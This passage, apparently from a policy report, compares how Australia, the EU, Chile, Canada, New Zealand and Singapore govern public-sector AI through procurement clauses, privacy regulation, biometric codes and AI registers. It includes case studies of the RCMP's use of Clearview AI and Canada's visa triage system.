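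An agency may assess one version of a system and soon be using another because the underlying model has changed. Under the Australian template, the seller may use only an underlying model that the contract names or the buyer has approved in writing. The seller must ask the buyer before making a change that would take the model outside the agreed requirements, which include its country of origin, its owner and the place where it processes data. A new version from the same company, running in the same data centre, could meet these requirements and still rank applicants differently. The seller would not have to ask about that change unless the buyer's specification also fixed the version or a minimum test result. If the buyer objects to a change, its remedy is to end the contract.

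The Australian clause also has a drafting error. The template contains one set of AI clauses for off-the-shelf systems and another for custom work, and buyers are supposed to delete the set they do not need. But in the off-the-shelf set, the buyer's power to refuse a model change refers to requests made under a clause in the custom set, so a buyer who followed the instructions would have a right that depends on a missing clause. A court would probably work out what the parties meant, but the error shows why the agency advises buyers to hire a lawyer.

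The European wording instead covers "substantial modifications", which are unplanned changes that affect compliance or alter the system's purpose. These changes require a new conformity check and updated documentation, and they allow another audit. The supplier initially decides whether a change was substantial.

The Australian template is stricter on incidents than the European clauses. If the seller is "aware or suspects" that an AI incident has occurred or that a hazard exists, it must tell the buyer immediately and stop the system. The product must also have a "circuit-breaker" that both the seller and the buyer can operate. The European clauses require the supplier to have procedures for reporting serious incidents and to inform the buyer when it corrects a fault.

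Suppliers can report only the problems they can see. The seller of the ranking software would notice a crash or a security breach, but only the benefit office's staff would know that 400 innocent applicants waited three extra weeks. A useful clause, which neither model spells out, would require the office to send its complaint and error figures to the supplier and the supplier to investigate.

### Liability and exit

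If the software causes loss, the contract determines who pays. Under the European clauses, the supplier covers third-party claims over infringements of intellectual property, data protection "or equivalent rights". An applicant who lost a home after a wrongful refusal would have a different kind of claim, so the office would have to argue that the right not to suffer discrimination, or the right to a benefit, is "equivalent". The buyer covers similar claims that arise from its own data, so if a tool was trained on the department's old case files, each side could argue that the other is liable.

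Australia's clauses contain a broader promise that the system does not discriminate and "does not cause harm to any person". The promise does not apply to the extent that the buyer contributed to the breach. The benefit office chose to check 500 applications and hold payments during the checks, and a supplier's lawyers would argue that those choices caused the harm. An agency that wants to rely on the promise needs records of which settings it changed and which came with the product.

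Contracts can also set terms for leaving a supplier. The European clauses require the supplier to return the buyer's data in a common file format and hand over the system's logs when the contract ends. The Australian template requires a fixed term with no automatic renewal. An agency with these terms would keep its records but not the model, and it would have to retrain staff and rebuild links to its other systems. Unless it can afford to do this, a threat to end the contract over an unwelcome model change will have little effect.

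The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* (2026) warns departments about this kind of lock-in. It also suggests that departments whose old systems are too costly to connect to AI could consider software as a service, a finished product that runs on the supplier's computers. The advice is sensible on cost, but it steers the departments with the weakest technology towards the products whose terms they are least able to change.

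### Chile's year of compulsory terms

There is little published evidence of governments using AI clauses, and the best of it comes from Chile. ChileCompra worked for two years with GobLab, a public innovation laboratory at the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, and tested draft terms on two purchases: a fraud detection model for the National Health Fund and a tool to measure the quality of legal services that the Public Defender's Office contracts out. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in procuring AI* (2025) reports that many potential suppliers, even large ones, did not know the ethical concepts in the tender documents, so GobLab had to write guides for them.

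The finished terms, ChileCompra's *Administrative Basis for the Procurement of Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2022), applied across the Chilean state. Kaye (2024), in *When Purchasing AI, Chile's Social Security and Medical Insurance Agency Grapples*, followed one agency that used them, SUSESO, which hears final administrative appeals over medical leave payments. About 80 staff handled some 200,000 claims in a year, or 2,500 each. In 2023 SUSESO signed two contracts under the compulsory terms, one for a model to speed up medical leave claims and the other for an outside audit of a model it already used on claims for work-related mental illness.

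The terms required bidders to address accuracy, transparency, explanation and bias, and to document the results. GobLab helped with the evaluation and attended weekly meetings on the claims model. The measures of bias included the gap between two groups' rates of favourable results and the ratio of those rates. For example, if the software favoured 60% of women's claims and 75% of men's, the gap would be 15 percentage points and the ratio 0.8. Kaye does not give the models' actual scores.

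Rodrigo Moya, who managed both projects, thought the compulsory terms had helped by forcing suppliers to analyse impacts and record their findings. The terms also led finance colleagues at SUSESO to take bias and transparency seriously, and Moya admitted that the requirement pushed him to spend time on these issues that he might otherwise have saved. His main complaint was that bid scoring gave more weight to price and competition than to a supplier's experience with data protection, bias and explainable models, so a firm weak on all three could win with a low price. The terms also gave no guidance on the roles of officials and software in making decisions.

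This is one official's account of two contracts, given before the claims model was in use. It still suggests that a model clause does little unless the rules for choosing the winner favor the firms best able to comply with it. It also supports compulsion, since Moya says he needed to be pushed.

ChileCompra revoked the terms in December 2023, along with its other templates, because a new procurement law required changes. They were replaced by a directive that makes recommendations for each stage of a purchase. In September 2025 the Open Contracting Partnership reported that officials were still updating the directive to fit the new law.

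### Who can negotiate

SUSESO was buying custom work from firms that wanted the contract. The Australian template treats such purchases differently from purchases of standard products. For custom work, or a standard product that the seller adapts, the seller must set up a system for managing AI risks and get the buyer's approval for it. For an off-the-shelf product, the buyer is responsible for refining the product and monitoring the refinements. This division is fair because a seller should not be responsible for changes it did not make, but it gives the buyer more work on products it understands less well.

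*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries in Canada's register of federal AI systems. Departments had built 43.3% of the systems themselves (about 177), outside vendors had supplied 38.1% (about 156), and 6.1% were open source. Microsoft supplied 46 systems, roughly three in ten of the vendor-supplied ones.

The count of 46 is only a rough guide to dependence. It gives a small pilot the same weight as a tool that thousands of officials use every day, and it may leave out systems that departments built themselves on Microsoft's cloud or models. Counting every mention of Microsoft in the register would probably give a higher figure. The in-house share is also a rough guide, because a department can write a chatbot's software and still rent the language model behind it on the owner's terms.

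Even a national government can be a small customer for a large AI vendor. New Zealand's core public service employs about 60,000 people. Buying Microsoft's Copilot assistant for all of them at US$30 a month each, its launch price for businesses, would cost about US$21.6 million a year. That would add less than 0.01 per cent to Microsoft's annual revenue of more than US$280 billion. Microsoft might agree to store the data in New Zealand or not to train on it, since many customers ask for the same things. But it would have little reason to let government auditors inspect the model or to delay an update until a benefit office had tested it.

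An agency has the most bargaining power before it signs. It can buy a less capable product from a firm that accepts its terms, or buy the standard product and not use it for decisions about people. After the contract is signed, the supplier can add an assistant to software the agency already uses, without a new tender in which the agency could set terms.

### Buying together

Canada has tried to make it easier for departments to find alternative AI suppliers. In 2018 Public Services and Procurement Canada invited AI companies to qualify for a shared list. According to its *Artificial intelligence source list*, 87 responded and 74 qualified, and the list appeared on 15 January 2019. Departments can run a shorter competition among the listed firms. The procurement department's *List of interested Artificial Intelligence (AI) suppliers* sorts them into three bands by the size of contract they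 may win, up to $1 million in the first and $4 million in the second. The government later reopened the list, and dozens of small and medium-sized Canadian firms applied, according to the Investigative Journalism Foundation.

The Canadian government vets companies for the list before anyone has proposed a particular system. Its *Invitation to Qualify to Artificial Intelligence Source List* requires suppliers to meet mandatory criteria for providing "responsible and effective AI services, solutions and products". Qualifying was not very difficult, since 85% of the first applicants were accepted. The benefit office would still have to check the ranking software and negotiate its own audit clause. The list also does not pool demand, so twenty departments that each buy a tool from the same listed firm may end up with twenty different contracts.

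In joint purchasing, one body negotiates for all agencies. In New Zealand, the Department of Internal Affairs negotiates framework agreements with large cloud suppliers, including Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and agencies then buy under the common terms. In Singapore, GovTech runs bulk tenders, each of which produces a panel of suppliers that many agencies can use. Like GovTech's shared tools, central buying lets one team of specialists serve every agency, but a weak clause spreads to all of them. An agency with unusual risks, such as a benefit office, also has less room to ask for stricter terms.

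Even a joint order from every agency in New Zealand would be the small order in the Copilot example, so pooling within one country helps most with suppliers for which a government is a major customer. For the largest companies, common wording may achieve more than common purchasing. If buyers in Australia, Canada and New Zealand all request the same clause, the supplier does the legal work once and gains access to three markets. The buyers would not need a treaty, because the European and Australian texts are public and any agency can adapt them. The Australian Government Solicitor notes in *Legal update no. 327* that the Australian clauses can go into other agreements with some tailoring.

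Departments can also share what they build. Canada's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator made a chatbot, CANChat, for its staff, and Das and colleagues found that several other departments had adopted or adapted it. The Justice Department's trials of AI tools for legal research resembled trials elsewhere in government. If departments pooled such results, the next buyer could use them to write its accuracy requirements, and would know before signing which suppliers' claims had proved accurate.

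## What privacy regulators can and cannot do

A privacy act imposes duties without anyone having to sign it, unlike a supplier's contract or New Zealand's Algorithm Charter for government agencies. Most software that ranks or scores people uses personal information, so the regulators who oversee these acts also supervise many government algorithms.

They issue three kinds of document. *Guidance* sets out how the regulator interprets existing law. It creates no new duties, but an agency that ignores it may have to defend itself to the same regulator after a complaint. A *binding code* changes legal duties without a new act, because parliament has already given the regulator the power to make one. A *finding* records whether an organisation broke the law in a particular case. The three countries' regulators have very different powers over public agencies:

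| | New Zealand | Canada (federal) | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance on AI or biometrics | Covers agencies and companies | Covers departments and companies | Covers companies only |
| Binding code | The Commissioner can issue one | The Commissioner has no such power | None covers agencies |
| After a finding against an agency | The Commissioner can order it to comply | The Commissioner can only recommend changes | The regulator has no jurisdiction |

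### New Zealand's guidance

In May 2018, the same month ministers announced the algorithm stocktake, the Privacy Commissioner and the government's chief data steward published six principles for the use of data and analytics. Agencies should deliver a clear public benefit, use data that suits the purpose, focus on people, be open, understand the limitations, and never let analytics entirely replace human oversight. The last principle is stricter than the charter, which allows fully automated systems, but like the charter, the principles have no legal force.

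In 2023 the Commissioner followed with guidance on how the Privacy Act's information privacy principles apply to AI. The Commissioner expects senior leaders to approve an AI tool, and expects staff to assess its privacy impact before using it, tell people about it, and review its output before acting on it. The act does not require a privacy impact assessment, so a benefit office would not break the law merely by skipping one. But the act does require reasonable steps to ensure that personal information is accurate before use, and an office without an assessment would struggle to show what steps it had taken.

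### Face recognition at a public counter

Unlike guidance, the Biometric Processing Privacy Code binds both public agencies and companies. It covers faces, voices and behaviour such as gait or typing rhythm. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Warner, 2025) traces the code to a position paper of October 2021 and notes the influence of an inquiry into face recognition at a large retailer. The Commissioner issued the code on 21 July 2025. It took effect on 3 November 2025 for new systems and on 3 August 2026 for those already in use. For biometrics, it replaces the Privacy Act's own principles and has the same legal status, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of New Zealand's *Privacy Commissioner announces new rules for biometrics* (2025).

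Suppose the benefit office wants a camera at its counter that compares every visitor's face with photographs of 40 people it has banned for threatening staff. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of New Zealand's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025* (2025) requires the benefit office to have a lawful purpose connected with its work, and protecting staff qualifies. The benefit office must also show that face recognition is necessary, meaning that it works and that no alternative with less privacy risk would reasonably work as well.

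The obvious alternative to the software is a guard with printed photographs. The code does not cover recognition that relies mainly on people, and the guard creates no digital record of anyone's face. Suppose the office has 100,000 visits a year and banned people try to enter 20 times. If the guard would recognise them 12 times and the software 18 times, the software might pass this part of the test because it is more effective, unless a cheap change such as a locked inner door would make the guard option equally effective.

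The office must then adopt reasonable safeguards. It could immediately delete every face that does not match, and have the guard compare each alert with the photograph before approaching anyone.

Finally, the office must believe, on reasonable grounds, that the scanning is proportionate to its likely effects on people. The software would stop six more banned visitors a year but would scan faces on 100,000 visits. If it wrongly flagged one visit in 10,000, it would also produce ten false alerts. The code sets no numerical threshold for this trade-off. A public benefit only has to outweigh the privacy risk, while a company that relies on its own private benefit must show that it does so "to a substantial degree". The office therefore has an easier test to meet than a supermarket, even though its visitors cannot take their housing claims elsewhere.

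The office must also consider the cultural effects on Māori. Under the code, misidentification that varies with ethnicity, sex, age or disability is a privacy risk, but such variation would be hard to detect at one counter. An agency that cannot yet show that its system works may run a trial of up to six months and extend it once by up to six more. A full year would produce about ten false alerts. If six of them involved Māori visitors, who made 30% of the visits, the software might be biased or the office might have had an unlucky year. The office would need the supplier's test results or data pooled from many counters to tell which. The trial postpones only the proof of necessity, so the safeguards and the proportionality test apply from the first day.

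The office must give visitors clear and conspicuous notice before or when the camera scans them, including whether they have an alternative. It does not have to publish its proportionality assessment, but it must tell visitors where to find the assessment if it has been published, or whether they can ask for it. The office can withhold notice if it reasonably believes this is necessary to enforce the law or protect public revenue. A benefit office could try to use that exception for hidden cameras aimed at fraud, but the cameras would still have to be necessary and proportionate, and those requirements have no such exception.

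The code would also generally stop the office from using software that claims to identify dishonest applicants by detecting nervousness in their faces. It bars agencies from inferring emotions except in a few cases, such as preventing a serious threat to someone's life.

As with the charter's risk matrix, the government office makes the first judgment itself, but the Privacy Commissioner can investigate that judgment and issue a compliance notice, which is an order to fix a breach of the Privacy Act. The first notice went to a public body, the Reserve Bank, in 2021 after a cyberattack.

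### Canada's privacy impact assessments

Canada's federal Privacy Commissioner has issued guidance on biometrics (summarised in Canadian Lawyer's *Federal privacy commissioner issues biometrics guidance for public and private sectors*) but cannot turn it into a code. The closest thing to a binding rule on new government systems is the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Privacy Practices* (2024), which requires a department to complete a privacy impact assessment before it starts a programme that uses personal information to make decisions about individuals. The department must also complete or update an assessment when it substantially changes such a programme, for instance by bringing in a contractor, new technology or a system covered by the directive on automated decisions. The benefit office's ranking software would therefore need both a privacy impact assessment and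 an algorithmic impact assessment.

The department sends the completed privacy assessment to the Secretariat and the Commissioner, considers and responds to any recommendations, and publishes a summary. It must review its measures against the risks every year. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2024) also requires departments to notify the Commissioner of planned initiatives that may affect people's privacy, early enough to discuss them. In parliamentary testimony republished on openparliament.ca, the Commissioner quoted this rule and asked departments to give notice "before, not after".

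The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) does not approve privacy impact assessment reports or programmes, and the Commissioner has no veto at this stage. *OPC's Guide to the Privacy Impact Assessment Process* explains that staff look at every report but select only some for closer review and formal recommendations, based on factors such as the sensitivity of the data and the number of people affected. Assessments have been a policy requirement since 2002, but the Privacy Act does not mention them, and the Commissioner has asked Parliament to make them a legal duty. Departments do not always comply. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described a Radio-Canada story about asylum seekers' personal information, in which one criticism was that nobody had completed an assessment.

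### The federal police and Clearview AI

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal police force, put these rules to a severe test when it bought two licences for Clearview AI's face-search software in October 2019. Its officers also opened 17 free trial accounts. Clearview, an American company, had copied more than three billion images from websites without people's consent. A customer uploads a photograph, and the software returns similar faces with links to the pages they came from.

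In January 2020 a member of parliament, Charlie Angus, complained to the Privacy Commissioner. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward* (2021), the RCMP first told investigators that it was not using Clearview. The internal experts its privacy staff had consulted did not know about the accounts. The RCMP corrected its answer only after someone stole Clearview's client list in February. It had also promised to assess the privacy impact of face recognition before using it, but by June, eight months after the first purchase, it had completed only the checklist for deciding whether an assessment is necessary.

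The RCMP reported 78 uses of Clearview's software: 19 to identify victims, 14 to find suspects and 45 as tests. Clearview's records showed 521 searches. The RCMP said one use could involve several searches of the same person, which is plausible, but it could not match the searches to the uses. Investigators linked about 6% of the searches to identifying child victims, the purpose the RCMP had emphasised in public, and could not account for about 85%.

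Daniel Therrien, the Commissioner at the time, based his legal finding on section 4 of the Privacy Act, which allows a federal institution to collect personal information only if it relates directly to one of the institution's programmes or activities. He reasoned that a police programme must be lawful, that Clearview had collected its images in breach of Canadian privacy law, and that the RCMP therefore broke section 4 when it collected them from Clearview. The RCMP argued that section 4 does not expressly require police to verify a supplier's legal authority, that the force lacked the expertise to do so, and that it could reasonably rely on Clearview's assurance that the images were publicly available.

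The RCMP's argument has some support in the text of section 4, which does not mention suppliers, and Therrien asked Parliament to clarify the section. But if police do not have to ask how a supplier got its data, they can buy information that the law forbids the supplier to collect. The RCMP also had little basis for relying on the assurance, because it did not try to check it.

The finding was not binding, so the RCMP could reject it and carry on. When investigators recommended that it stop using Clearview during the investigation, the force said it would continue for child exploitation cases and emergencies. Its use ended in July 2020 because Clearview withdrew from Canada while the Commissioner and three provincial regulators were investigating the company itself.

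The force did accept all the recommendations. In March 2021 it set up the National Technology Onboarding Program, which assesses investigative tools for operational need, public benefit, and compliance with privacy, legal and ethical standards. In the year to March 2025, RCMP privacy staff reviewed 18 questionnaires from the programme, according to the force's *2024-2025 Annual Report to Parliament on the Administration of the Privacy Act* (2025). The force also disclosed that its child exploitation centre uses face matching to sort large collections of images before staff examine them.

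Other changes took longer. Therrien told members of parliament that he expected the RCMP to need more than the year it had agreed to (testimony on openparliament.ca). In 2025 the RCMP's policy on face recognition was still a draft. An internal RCMP audit covering April 2019 to December 2021 found that governance of new investigative technology was fragmented and concentrated on expensive projects. Governance of that kind would easily miss free trial accounts like those officers opened with Clearview.

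The RCMP's record on other findings is similar. In March 2021 the Commissioner found that its background checks on people who work with vulnerable groups wrongly used information such as mental health incidents without informed consent. Four years later the revised policy was still under internal review. In March 2025 the Commissioner closed a case about a lost, unencrypted storage device with data on more than 1,700 people. The Commissioner classed it as "well-founded and unresolved" because the force had not committed to a timetable for the fixes.

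### The proposed powers

In April 2026 the Canadian government opened a review of the Privacy Act, which covers more than 250 institutions (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Government of Canada launches review of the Privacy Act*, 2026). Under one proposal, the Privacy Commissioner could require an institution to write, publish and report on a plan to correct a breach, and could go to the Federal Court if the institution failed to comply (Gowling WLG, *Canada launches review of the Privacy Act*). In August the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) argued that the Commissioner should also be able to issue orders. A report on the consultation is expected in the winter of 2026–27 (Deeth Williams Wall, *From Paper Files to Digital Trust*, 2026).

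A corrective plan would have helped in the Clearview case, where the RCMP agreed to the remedies but was slow to deliver them. It would have done less to stop the searches during the investigation. The pending privacy bill for business, C-36, is tougher. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada noted that it would create a commission that can issue orders and financial penalties. If Parliament passed both reforms as proposed, a lender that misused personal information could be fined, while a welfare department that did the same would have to write a corrective plan.

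### Singapore's exemption

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission published advisory guidelines in March 2024 on the use of personal data in AI systems that make recommendations or decisions. They explain when a company can train a model on customers' data without asking for new consent, and what it should tell people about automated decisions. They do not apply to government benefit offices, because the Personal Data Protection Act exempts public agencies.

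The exemption depends on an organisation's legal form more than on whether it serves the public. After hackers stole the records of 1.5 million patients in 2018, the commission fined SingHealth, a public hospital group, S$250,000 and its technology provider S$750,000. Both were companies, so the act covered them. Since a 2021 amendment, the act has also covered private firms that handle data on an agency's behalf. If the supplier of the ranking software leaked applicants' records, the commission could fine the supplier but could not investigate the benefit office for sharing more data than the supplier needed.

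Inside government, Instruction Manual 8 and the 2018 act on public-sector data replace the privacy act. The government justifies the separate regime partly by agencies' need to share data and deliver services jointly, which would be harder if each agency had to obtain consent. That may be a reason for different rules on consent, but an independent regulator could still enforce whatever rules apply to agencies, as New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner does.

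### Lawful data, unfair results

Even a strong privacy regulator would struggle to fix the ranking software's main fault, which is that it delays payments to 400 people who made no mistake. The software correctly gives each flagged application a 20% chance of error, and the office may have collected all the data behind that score lawfully, kept it secure and used it only for the stated purpose. Privacy law can require the office to correct a wrong income figure, but it can't make the office decide that a hit rate of one in five is too low to justify delaying payments.

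Errors in a formula can also escape privacy regulators. In New Zealand, the Southern district's waiting-list tool gave deprivation far more influence than its designers intended, although nothing suggested that the hospital had any patient's address or waiting time wrong.

Unfairness between groups is mainly a matter for human rights law. A privacy regulator might ask whether the office needed to know which applicants were single parents, but checking single parents more often than couples would not in itself breach privacy law. New Zealand's biometric code brings some bias within privacy law by defining it as a privacy risk. The Commissioner could perhaps write a similar code for risk scores, though it would still cover only personal information.

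Some government algorithms can do harm without using personal information. Suppose a government office used published statistics on rents and unemployment to choose which suburbs to target for extra checks. Under the Canadian guide to privacy impact assessments, a programme that involves no personal information probably needs no assessment, yet applicants in the targeted suburbs would face more scrutiny than those in other suburbs. A chatbot that collects no personal information can also do harm if it wrongly tells students they do not qualify for support.

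## What public registers and published assessments show about compliance

Canada's Privacy Commissioner investigated the police use of Clearview because a member of parliament complained. Complaints can expose individual cases that go wrong, but to measure how often agencies follow the rules, outsiders need a list of the systems agencies use and a list of the assessments they have published. If every system needed an assessment, dividing the number of published assessments by the number of systems would give a compliance rate. Of the three countries, only Canada publishes enough for anyone to attempt this calculation. Singapore's agencies rate their systems internally, and New Zealand's have published almost nothing to count.

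### From one assessment to 32

Canadian departments were slow to publish algorithmic impact assessments. In the directive's early days, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported that a newspaper had found only one, submitted by the Treasury Board itself. By April 2024, four years after departments had to comply, there were 18, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. The pace then increased. The World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 that August, and Mabkhout counted 32 in 2026, which is 14 more in roughly two years.

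Some newer assessments cover sensitive systems. The government's Open Government Portal lists an assessment, released in June 2025, of a system used to inspect employers of temporary foreign workers. The immigration department added one for face recognition in the passport programme that August and another for study permit extensions in November. According to the Open Government Partnership, the Treasury Board has been making the questionnaire easier to use and more flexible for low-impact systems "in order to encourage compliance". This suggests that officials thought compliance could be better.

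Departments must also keep published assessments up to date, which is harder to check from outside. The portal shows when each record last changed, but a change may not mean a new assessment. The records for a pandemic tool that read proof of vaccination and for a hiring pilot at a different institution both changed on 21 November 2024, and two immigration records changed the next day. These changes look more like catalogue maintenance than several departments reassessing their systems in the same week.

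### Why 4% is not a failure rate

The most quoted figure on Canadian compliance is that only 4% of 303 listed tools, or about 12, had a public government assessment in April 2024. It comes from the Tracking Automated Government register, which Joanna Redden of Western University spent two years compiling from news reports, documents tabled in Parliament and access-to-information requests. The register followed a British model, the Public Law Project's register of the same name, which flags tools that have no data protection assessment. Federal bodies used 95% of the tools on Redden's list. Das and colleagues repeat the 4% figure in their study of the federal AI register. The portal held 18 assessments at the time, so some probably covered tools missing from Redden's list, or several covered the same tool.

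Taken alone, 4% sounds as if departments ignored the directive 96% of the time. But the directive applies only to systems that contribute to an administrative decision, and Redden collected every kind of tool. When reporters asked about the gap, a Treasury Board spokesperson said that many federal uses of AI have no direct impact on individuals or businesses. The spokesperson had an interest in that answer, but the tools on Redden's list largely bear it out:

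| Tool | Does the directive probably apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Software that finds marine mammals in aerial images | No | Nobody's rights or benefits depend on it |
| Voice commands on navy ships | No | It makes no administrative decision, and the armed forces are outside the directive |
| Software that predicts how a court would rule in a tax case | No | The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt |
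| National Defence's use of AI to shortlist job candidates, which ended in March 2021 | No | The directive did not cover hiring until 2023 |
| Software that flags bankruptcy filings for possible non-compliance | Yes, if it dates from after April 2020 | An analyst evaluates each flagged case |
| Software that sorts visitor visa applications | Yes | It helps to decide eligibility, and the department has published an assessment |

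The bankruptcy tool shows why nobody can simply exclude the exempt tools and recalculate. Redden often could not find out when an agency had introduced a system or whether the agency still used it. Without a start date, an outsider cannot tell whether an unassessed system breaks the directive or predates it.

The makers of the university register described it in The Conversation as a start, limited by how little information was public, and did not present it as a compliance audit. They argued that an independent public authority with its own resources should maintain such a list.

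### A better denominator

The federal government published its own AI register, with 409 entries, on 28 November 2025. It is a better starting point because most entries give a system's status and whether it uses personal information. According to Das and colleagues, 39% of the systems are in production and 44% are in development. A department does not have to publish an assessment until shortly before launch, so the systems in development can be set aside, leaving about 160 in production.

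Many of those 160 make no decisions about people. The register does not record which systems make such decisions, but its field on personal information is a rough proxy, since an official can rarely decide someone's benefit or visa without personal information. Across the whole register, 21.4% of systems use personal information and 24.4% of entries do not specify. The table compares Mabkhout's 32 assessments with several possible denominators. The last three rows assume that systems in production use personal information as often as the others in the register.

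| Denominator | Systems | 32 assessments as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry in the register | 409 | 8% |
| Systems in production | 160 | 20% |
| In production and known to use personal information | 34 | 94% |
| The same, if unspecified entries use it as often as the others | 45 | 71% |
| The same, if every unspecified entry uses it | 73 | 44% |

The range from 44% to 94% is too wide to serve as a compliance rate, and several things push the shares up. The 32 assessments include ones for tools that departments no longer use, such as the pandemic tool that read proof of vaccination. Some may cover automated systems that are not AI, which the directive includes and the register does not. According to the OECD, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat compiled the register from existing sources, including published assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary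 questions. A system with a published assessment was therefore almost certain to be listed, while a system without one was listed only if it appeared in another source. Departments then verified the list, according to the Secretariat's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, but a department that had skipped an assessment had little reason to volunteer the system.

Other factors reduce the number of systems that need an assessment. Most systems from before April 2020 are exempt, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) dates the earliest federal system in use to 1994. Many tools also use personal information without making decisions, such as one that transcribes interviews. The estimate therefore cannot show whether departments have assessed most of the systems they should have, but it does suggest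 that most of the tools without assessments on Redden's list never needed one.

Matching the two lists by name would give a better answer than dividing one total by the other. A researcher could download the register, pick out the systems in production that use personal information, and look for each on the portal. This would take days, since there are between 34 and 73 names. The researcher would then have to ask each department why the remaining systems had no assessment, since some would be exempt. Das and colleagues report that few entries show a completed assessment, but they do not publish a matched count.

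### What the register leaves out

Das and colleagues read the whole register to see how it represents officials' judgment, the work around each system and the system's uncertainty. They found that 86.3% of the systems are for government staff. Such systems can still affect the public. The benefit office's ranking software, for example, would also count as a staff tool. One real entry describes software that highlights "essential details" for officers who review employers' applications to hire foreign workers. Only staff see its output, but the officers' decisions affect the employer and the worker.

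In their register entries, departments wrote a good deal about reducing workloads and clearing backlogs but rarely explained how staff learn to use a system, what its errors look like or what an official does with its output. The border agency's entry for its Fuzzy Search tool is the clearest example. The tool ranks possible matches, flags high-risk travellers and goods, and draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. The entry has little detail on how officers review the flags, so a traveller pulled aside for questioning could not learn from it whether the officer had to act on the flag.

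Das and colleagues interpret such gaps as a choice about what counts as accountability. They argue that registers shape which responsibilities people can see, and warn of a "performative compliance exercise". That is a strong reading of a first draft, which the government called a "minimum viable product", an early version with basic features for gathering feedback. Officials assembled it from documents written for other purposes, and its form had no space for some of the missing information. The law professor Teresa Scassa points out in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that no field covers human oversight or links to a system's published assessment. Officials also had no obvious place to describe training. Das and colleagues worked only from the entries, so they could not tell how well the border agency trains its officers.

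The register's coverage is also uneven. It includes 42 institutions, which Das and colleagues compare with the more than 200 in the federal government. The directive covers only about 97 bodies, and some small ones may use no AI, so 42 is a better result than that comparison suggests. But readers cannot tell whether an institution missing from the register uses no AI or did not report. A handful of institutions, including Statistics Canada and the National Research Council, account for most of the entries. The register also leaves out AI embedded in low-risk commercial products, such as virtual assistants and spell checkers.

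The most conspicuous name missing from the register is Chinook, a tool that the immigration department has used since 2018 to process visa applications faster by condensing each applicant's file into a simplified view. Immigration lawyers complained that officers sometimes relied on the condensed version and issued refusals in stock phrases that seemed unconnected to the evidence. Das and colleagues could not tell whether the department had left Chinook out of the register or listed it under another name. The department says Chinook is a Microsoft Excel tool, not AI, and makes no decisions itself.

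If that description is accurate, Chinook is not AI and an AI register can leave it out. It could still need an assessment, because the directive is not limited to AI and covers summaries that help an official decide eligibility. However, Chinook dates from 2018, and a tool that old is exempt unless the department has significantly modified it since April 2020. Chinook may therefore be missing from the register and have no assessment, though lawyers have criticised it more than most tools that appear on both lists.

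A second version of the register is due by the end of 2026, and in June the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat recorded that drafting was on schedule. The public could comment on the first version from January to March, and the Secretariat promised to publish a summary of the responses in the fall. The government has committed to including how a model was trained, what data it uses, and the measures for quality, bias, privacy, security and accountability. That would fill several of the gaps that Das and colleagues found. The government did not mention human review or links to assessments in the commitment, so whether they are included depends on how officials interpret "accountability".

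Other countries publish more. The Dutch register listed more than 1,300 algorithms from 326 public bodies when the Open Government Partnership described it, though that total includes cities as well as ministries. Scassa found 13 Dutch entries on policing, including face recognition and predictive policing, which undercuts the argument that police tools are always too sensitive to list. The Dutch entries also identify the specific data points a system uses, whereas a Canadian entry might give only a category of documents.

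### A visa system and its applicants

Counting assessments does not show whether they help the people they are meant to protect. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines one system that the immigration department had assessed, comparing the official documents with what applicants wrote to each other online.

The system sorts visitor visa applications from outside Canada by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. Only officers can refuse applicants, and they also screen those the software finds eligible to check that nothing else bars them from entering Canada. The department rated the system level II and judged that it has little or no effect on people's rights and freedoms. The National Research Council reviewed it and praised its use of a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of simple tests. The reviewers suggested trying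 more complex models, but the department kept the tree because it is easier to explain.

The department also withholds the triage rules and the software's analysis from officers to avoid influencing their decisions. An officer who receives an application with eligibility still undecided could nevertheless infer that the software did not approve it. Nothing in the study shows that officers do this.

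To get the applicants' side, the team collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration in September 2025. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics. Three topics, containing roughly 160 posts (about 5%), dealt with visitor visas, and the researchers analysed these posts closely. They found three mismatches between the documents and the applicants' experience.

Applicants did not know how officials judged them. One person wrote about a friend who was refused a visa for a four-hour layover in Canada. The refusal letter cited insufficient assets, and the person asked whether the C$1,500 the friend had reported for the stay was not enough. The published assessment describes the algorithm as easy to interpret but gives little detail about the features it uses or how it defines complexity, so reading it would not have answered the question. Applicants compared bank balances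 and advised each other on which documents to add.

Applicants also thought their nationality mattered. They asked whether a US visa would speed up the process and whether the country they applied from made a difference. The department's documents describe checks for gender bias but contain little on nationality or wealth, which worried applicants most.

The department's assessment rates the system's effects as moderate and reversible, but waiting did more damage than that. One applicant saw the official processing time rise from about 210 days to over 390. Another, who was pregnant and due in November, wanted her parents to come and help after an earlier refusal. A visa granted in January would reverse that refusal but come too late for the birth.

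People post on such forums when they are confused or unhappy, so the posts cannot show how common these experiences are. Moderators or users had also deleted some posts before the team collected them, perhaps including the most sensitive. More seriously, applicants hardly ever mentioned the software, and nobody outside the department can tell which of their cases it handled. The triage system may have shortened the wait for straightforward applicants without affecting anybody else. The letter about the C$1,500 came from an officer and would have been just as unhelpful in a department without computers. The study therefore does not show that automated triage harmed these applicants. It shows, more narrowly, that applicants still could not find out what they wanted to know after the department had assessed the system, obtained a peer review and published both.

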